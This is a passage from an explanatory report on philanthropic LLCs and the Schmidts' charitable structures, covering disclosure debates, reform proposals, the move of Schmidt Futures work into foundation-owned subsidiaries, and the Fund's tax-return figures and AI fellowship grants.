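A donor who uses an LLC accepts none of those terms and can take the money back. Brakman Reiser and Dean object because they think the rules not only protect a tax break but also give the public some control over how very rich people use philanthropy to pursue their own social agendas, including when they give, what they give to and whether they keep their promises. Amarante (2018), another legal scholar, also argues that LLCs worsen the traditional problems of philanthropy by avoiding the restrictions on foundations.

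Defenders reply that the restrictions on foundations prevent useful work. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the LLC of Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, has committed $3 billion to medical research, invested in a company that turns captured carbon dioxide into products, built software for scientists and teachers, and paid for advocacy on housing and immigration. A single foundation would struggle to do all of this. The owner of an LLC also gets no tax deduction for putting money into it and must pay tax on its income.

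Brakman Reiser and Dean agree that the tax cost exists but consider it small and largely avoidable. Owners can wait to put money into the LLC until it is ready to make a charitable grant, then deduct the grant. Estate tax is a bigger threat because it can take 40% of whatever remains in the LLC above the exemption when the owner dies. Owners can avoid it by spending the money before then or leaving the LLC to charity.

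A better defence than the tax argument is that giving through an LLC is no more secretive than writing a personal cheque. Someone who gives $2 million to a university from a bank account also gets a deduction without publishing anything. If that is acceptable, it is hard to see why the same gift should become public because a company's staff helped to choose it. The critics' best answer is that an organisation with expert staff, programmes and a public name can shape a field or a government office in a way that few individual donors can, and that people may mistake it for a foundation, which has to account for its money.

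Only part of this criticism applies to Schmidt Futures. The Schmidts could not take back money that was already in the Fund or at Schwab Charitable. The objection about disclosure is much stronger, because outsiders often could not tell which payer had funded a project.

### Voluntary disclosure

Some donors publish more than the law requires. Inside Philanthropy's *What Exactly Is a Philanthropic LLC?* ranks the main arrangements from most to least open.

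| Rank | Arrangement | Example | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LLC alongside a foundation | Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | The foundation's grants |
| 2 | LLC with grantmaking nonprofits | Bill Gates's Breakthrough Energy | The nonprofits' grants, but not their donors |
| 3 | LLC with a grant database but no foundation | Ballmer Group | The donor's own list, with no public filing to compare it with |
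| 4 | LLC that publicises selected work | Laurene Powell Jobs's Emerson Collective | Some recipients, often without amounts |
| 5 | Donors who stay hidden | Unknown | Nothing |

Schmidt Futures does not appear in the ranking. It would probably belong in the first group because of the Fund, but that group is very mixed. Arnold Ventures, which is also in the group, told the public that it consisted of a foundation, a donor-advised fund and an advocacy group, and it disclosed grants from both the foundation and the donor-advised fund. Schmidt Futures did not direct readers to the Fund's return.

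The weaknesses of voluntary lists are that the donor decides what goes in and can remove the list at any time. Arnold Ventures took its database offline, saying that few people used it, according to a later survey of climate donors, *Legacy Foundations Love Listing Out Their Grants. Billionaire Givers?* (Kavate, 2024). Kavate puts the Schmidt Family Foundation among "The Publicists", donors that promote their grantmaking but offer no database of grants.

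A foundation does not guarantee openness either. Michael Bloomberg's foundation reported $977 million in grants for 2022, but his whole philanthropic operation distributed $1.7 billion, so the foundation's tax return left out more than 40% of the total. Google co-founder Larry Page's foundation has recently sent 99% of its grants to donor-advised funds, where the public can no longer trace the money.

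### Proposals for reform

Brakman Reiser and Dean suggest making voluntary promises enforceable. An LLC could authorise a watchdog to have it permanently taxed as a corporation, separately from its owner, if the LLC stopped publishing what it had promised. This would give the owner a financial reason to keep publishing. The scheme would require no new law, but it depends on donors volunteering for the penalty, and the most secretive donors are the least likely to do so.

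Their other proposal is to relax some foundation rules as an experiment, particularly those on investments and dealings with insiders, and study the results. This might bring back donors who chose an LLC for its flexibility, but it would do little to attract those who wanted privacy or the right to change their minds.

Congress has paid more attention to donor-advised funds. The Accelerating Charitable Efforts Act, which John and Laura Arnold helped promote, would have sped up payouts from those accounts, but it stalled. Inside Philanthropy notes that the bill did not focus on disclosure.

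Even a law requiring every philanthropic LLC to publish its grants would have only partly resolved the dispute over the fellows. It would have revealed any payment from Futures Action Network to the federation, but a payment from Schwab Charitable would still have appeared without the Schmidts' names.

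## 2023 to 2026: the work moves into companies owned by the foundation

By May 2024, Schmidt Futures' online FAQ listed a new operator, Schmidt Futures Projects, LLC, a subsidiary of the Fund. The page no longer mentioned Futures Action Network, the Schmidts' private company.

The couple founded a second subsidiary, Schmidt Sciences, LLC, in 2024 to bring together their science programmes. It works in AI and advanced computing, astrophysics and space, biosciences, climate, and "science systems". It also took over AI2050, a fellowship programme for AI researchers that Schmidt Futures launched in 2022.

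### How an LLC can be a nonprofit

Schmidt Sciences' *FAQs* describes the company as a "501(c)3 non-profit organization", a reference to the section of the tax code that covers charities. An LLC can use that description if a charity is its only owner, because tax law then treats the LLC as a disregarded entity that shares its owner's exemption.

Other evidence suggests that the Fund is the only owner, though the word "subsidiary" alone doesn't prove it. The tax number that Schmidt Sciences gives on the page is the same one that appears on the Fund's 2021 return. The Fund's 2024 return, as extracted by ProPublica, also lists Stuart Feldman, the president of Schmidt Sciences, with pay of $683,667.

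If Schmidt Sciences is a disregarded entity, its grants should appear on the Fund's Form 990-PF. Printing the tax number improves disclosure because it helps readers find that return, but the return's combined totals don't show Schmidt Sciences' own budget.

### The Fund already had subsidiaries in 2021

The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation had been running projects this way for several years. On its 2021 return, it listed among its officers the heads of two of its direct charitable activities, the Special Competitive Studies Project and Convergent Research. Yll Bajraktari appears as chief executive of "SSCSP" and Adam Marblestone as chief executive of "CRLLC", presumably the Schmidt Special Competitive Studies Project and Convergent Research LLC.

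The public saw the competitiveness project as a separate organisation. When Schmidt Futures announced AI2050, it called the project a "bipartisan, non-profit initiative" that Eric and Wendy Schmidt had formed in October 2021. Eric Schmidt's website lists the project and Schmidt Sciences separately.

The Tech Transparency Project, the watchdog group that criticised Schmidt Futures in 2022, found no separate registration for the competitiveness project. The project was probably a disregarded entity, which would explain the missing registration, but the 2021 return shows that it belonged to the Fund without describing its legal form.

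Both projects soon grew. Granted AI, a commercial grants database, lists direct spending of $13.4 million on the competitiveness project and $4.4 million on Convergent Research, compared with $2.0 million and $1.0 million in 2021. The higher figures are undated, but 2022 fits best because Convergent Research seems to have left the Fund around then.

The Fund apparently handed its stake in the project to a separate organisation, Convergent Research Inc., through an unusual grant in 2022. GrantExec's list of the Fund's grants for that year includes $8.2 million in cash and an LLC interest worth $964,687 to Convergent Research. Marblestone was on the Fund's staff list for 2022 but not for 2023. The Fund's return now lists Convergent Research as an outside recipient, with at least $26.0 million in grants in 2024.

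The competitiveness project's position is less clear. The Fund paid Bajraktari $579,500 in 2022, and according to the 2023 return, his role ended that May. The 2024 return lists him as chief executive again, but with no pay, while the project's executive vice president received $418,971. Bajraktari may have worked unpaid in 2024, or another organisation may have paid him.

### Why the structure changed

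Neither FAQ page gives a reason for the change. The criticism in 2022 is a plausible one, since the timing fits and the new structure largely resolves the complaint that a private company had no duty to publish its grants. But the Fund already had projects of its own in 2021, before the dispute over federal staff, so the Schmidts may simply have extended an arrangement that suited them.

Growth may also have been a reason for the move, because bringing the staff into a subsidiary removes the need to justify ever larger fees to the donors' own company. The 2024 return's list of contractors would show whether the Fund still paid Futures Action Network, but ProPublica's summary omits it.

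Tax is a less likely motive, because the Schmidts could already deduct gifts to the Fund. The move also restricted them, since a foundation's subsidiary cannot lobby or invest as freely as a private company. By May 2024 Schmidt Futures described mixing charitable and non-charitable money as part of its "historic" activities, which suggests it had stopped.

Eric Braverman, who had run Schmidt Futures, left the Fund's board in August 2023. The return doesn't give a reason, so it doesn't show whether he left because of the reorganisation.

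### What became of Schmidt Futures

In May 2024 Schmidt Futures still described itself as active, supporting projects on "specific, finite problems" that combined talent and technology. Its status since then is uncertain. Granted AI reports that the Schmidts dissolved it in 2024, but its profile is unreliable. It describes Schmidt Sciences as a new name for Schmidt Futures, although the two had separate operating companies, and says Braverman "remains CEO".

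The Fund's 2024 return lists heads for Schmidt Sciences, the competitiveness project and two other units, but nobody with a Schmidt Futures title. This is only weak evidence that Schmidt Futures had closed, because the list covers only officers and the best-paid staff. At least one of the initiative's main programmes survived, Rise, which is for talented teenagers. In 2024 the Fund paid the Rhodes Trust $5.9 million for awards to 305 people in Rise.

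### What the Fund received and spent

The Fund's spending rose steeply from 2022.

| Year | Contributions received | Charitable disbursements | Total assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $25.6 million | $30.1 million | $448.1 million |
| 2019 | $106.9 million | $68.6 million | $585.8 million |
| 2020 | $335.3 million | $50.1 million | $1,055.7 million |
| 2021 | $359.5 million | $60.2 million | $1,715.6 million |
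| 2022 | $23.3 million | $160.4 million | $1,117.7 million |
| 2023 | $233.7 million | $254.7 million | $1,403.0 million |
| 2024 | $255.3 million | $315.9 million | $1,589.5 million |

From 2018 to 2021 the Fund mostly accumulated money, taking in $827.2 million and disbursing $209.1 million, about a quarter as much. Over the next three years it disbursed $730.9 million, $218.7 million more than it received.

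The Fund still held $1.59 billion at the end of 2024, because investment gains largely made up for its spending. Its net assets fell by $644.8 million in 2022, but its expenses exceeded its income by only $59.5 million that year. Falling share prices, which reduced the value of its investments, probably account for most of the rest.

According to Granted AI, the payout rule required the Fund to distribute $66.7 million for 2024. The Fund disbursed nearly five times that, so the rule did not require this spending.

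The table covers only one payer, so it can't show how much the Schmidts' total giving grew. Some of the increase may have gone to work that Schwab Charitable or the couple's private companies used to fund. Two projects from the Schmidt Futures years are possible examples. The Fund granted $117,481 for M²LInES, the climate-modelling project, in 2021, but paid New York University $2.3 million for it in 2024. Its funding for Rubin Observatory software rose from $25,000 to at least $2.7 million. The Fund may have taken over these costs from another payer, or the projects may just have grown.

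The contributions did not all come from the Schmidts either. According to Granted AI, the Mastercard Impact Fund gave $2 million in 2023.

Databases measure the Fund's "giving" in different ways, so figures for the same year can differ widely. Granted AI lists a peak of $374.7 million in 2023, but that is the Fund's total expenses, which include investment costs, taxes and grants promised for later years. For 2024 it lists both $228.7 million and $244.1 million. The lower figure is probably the cost of grants recorded in the Fund's accounts, and the higher one the cash it paid out.

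On a cash basis, about $71.8 million of the Fund's 2024 disbursements went on things other than grants, such as staff, advisers and programmes it ran itself, compared with $24.5 million in 2021. The $71.8 million must cover the year's running costs for Schmidt Sciences, the other subsidiaries and the Fund itself. It is the closest an outsider can get to Schmidt Sciences' budget.

### 2025 and 2026

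The latest return in the public databases is for 2024. Kindora's *Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation*, a profile on another commercial grants site, labels its figures 2025, but its totals for revenue, expenses and assets match the 2024 return. The delay is normal. The Fund signed its 2021 return on 14 November 2022, with an extension, and on the same schedule would file its 2025 return in November 2026. A grant paid in January 2025 can therefore stay out of public view for almost two years.

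No total for the couple's giving has been published for either year. In 2024 the Schmidt Family Foundation gave $185.4 million and held $2.0 billion in assets, according to Grantable's *The Schmidt Family Foundation*. Adding the Fund's $244.1 million brings that year's grants from the couple's two main grantmaking foundations to $429.5 million. This sum leaves out the Schmidt Ocean Institute, any grants from donor-advised funds and anything the couple gave personally.

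The only funding figures after 2024 come from announcements. Granted AI lists three from late 2025: $45 million for research on the carbon cycle, $18 million for AI2050 fellows and $11 million for work that combines AI with the humanities. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences committed $26 million to climate research in August and up to $20 million to eight researchers in September, according to its *Bold science, deep and continuous collaborations*. These sums can't be added into an annual total because the list is incomplete and such awards often run for several years.

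### Looking for an AI2050 award

An AI2050 fellowship is a good test of how well outsiders can trace money through the new structure. The programme is part of a five-year, $125 million commitment, according to Schmidt Sciences' *AI & Advanced Computing*. Eric Schmidt and James Manyika co-chair the programme.

The fellows chosen for 2024 included Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. Schmidt Sciences describes his project as finding ways to put a limit on the probability that an AI model will behave badly in rare cases that testing may miss. The announcement names the fellow, his university and his subject. Because Schmidt Sciences belongs to the Fund, the obvious place to look for the payment is the Fund's return.

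The grant may be listed without Grosse's name. In its 2021 return, the Fund reported grants under Polymaths, a similar programme for established scientists, as $500,000 each to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Tel Aviv University for the research of an unnamed "principal leader". The entry to look for is therefore a payment to the University of Toronto, ideally with AI2050 in the purpose column.

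Kindora lists the Fund's 50 largest grants for 2024. None went to the University of Toronto, and none mentions AI2050 or AI safety.

The Fund may still have paid, because the smallest grant on Kindora's list is $1.2 million. The University of Pennsylvania's *Schmidt Sciences to Award $12 Million to Advance Research on Beneficial AI* gives the total for the 2024 fellows, five of whom were senior. A notice on Stony Brook University's website, credited to Schmidt Futures, puts the number of early-career fellows at 19 and their awards at up to $300,000 over two years. If all 19 received the maximum, they would take $5.7 million and leave an average of $1.26 million for each senior fellow. A senior award might just have been large enough for the list if it was paid all at once, but yearly instalments would have been well below $1.2 million each.

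The payment to Toronto is much more likely to appear in the rest of the return. According to Grantable, the Fund reported 379 grants for 2024, worth $244.1 million. The 50 largest total $172.8 million, so the other 329 average about $217,000, roughly the size of an AI2050 instalment. The full return must list the recipient and purpose of every grant. If Toronto is not among the recipients, the payment may have come in 2025 or from a different payer.

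Other AI spending is easier to trace. UC San Diego announced that it had joined a $148 million Schmidt Futures programme to bring AI into postdoctoral research. Kindora's list includes grants for "Schmidt AI in Science postdocs" to Oxford, Michigan and Imperial College London, totalling $6.0 million. The Fund also gave $10.4 million to Kyutai, a Paris laboratory, and $10 million to FutureHouse for its "AI Scientist" programme.

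Schmidt Sciences announced its $10 million AI safety science programme, with 27 projects, in February 2025, too late for the 2024 return. Most of the payments would appear in the 2025 return at the earliest. The awards average about $370,000, so they too would probably be too small for a list of the largest grants.

### Funding "from any source"

The Fund may not be the only payer. Schmidt Sciences normally doesn't let universities spend any of an award on overheads, and the most it allows is 10%. In the FAQ it applies this policy to "any contribution or funding it recommends from any source". The wording is similar to acknowledgements in scientific papers that credited money to the Schmidts "by recommendation of" Schmidt Futures.

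The phrase may be a legal precaution to cover projects that Schmidt Sciences funds jointly with other donors. It would also cover a grant that Schmidt Sciences staff recommend to the Schmidts' donor-advised account at Schwab Charitable, and that grant would not appear on the Fund's return. Schmidt Sciences does not publish how much of the money it announces comes from the Fund.

Work that the subsidiaries do themselves is also hard to trace, because the return lists individual grants but gives only broad totals for most other costs. In January 2026 Schmidt Sciences announced a space telescope, Lazuli, and three observatories on the ground. The Fund's 2024 grants include $7.2 million to the California Institute of Technology for one of the observatories, a radio telescope, and $3.5 million to other institutions for the other two. Lazuli is not named in any of the 50 largest grants. If a subsidiary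 was already paying contractors to develop it, the cost would be included in the Fund's professional fees, other expenses or assets, and the return might not name the telescope.
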